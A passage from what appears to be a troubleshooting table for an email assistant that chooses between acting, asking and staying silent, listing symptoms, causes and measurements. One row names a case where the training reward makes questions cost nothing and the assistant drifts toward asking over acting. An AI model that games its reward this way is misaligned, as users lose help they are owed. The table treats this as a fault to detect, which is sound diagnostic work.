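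| Users accept drafts but rewrite them later | Checking takes longer than expected, or the assistant gets details wrong | How much of each draft survives, and the total time spent on it |
| The assistant starts asking more and acting less | An update changed its probabilities, or its training reward makes questions free | The shares of acting, asking and silence on the same saved emails before and after the update |
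| The assistant rarely steps in when missed help becomes more costly | The code has the formula reversed, or the model ignores the costs | Whether raising M lowers the threshold in a test |
| Test results are good but users complain | The test had too many cases where users wanted help, or ignored timing | The results after adjusting for the real share of wanted entries, and complaints about interruptions |
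| Users leave without complaining | The assistant seldom helps, or a few bad mistakes put them off | How many users stay in each randomly assigned group, and what departing users say |
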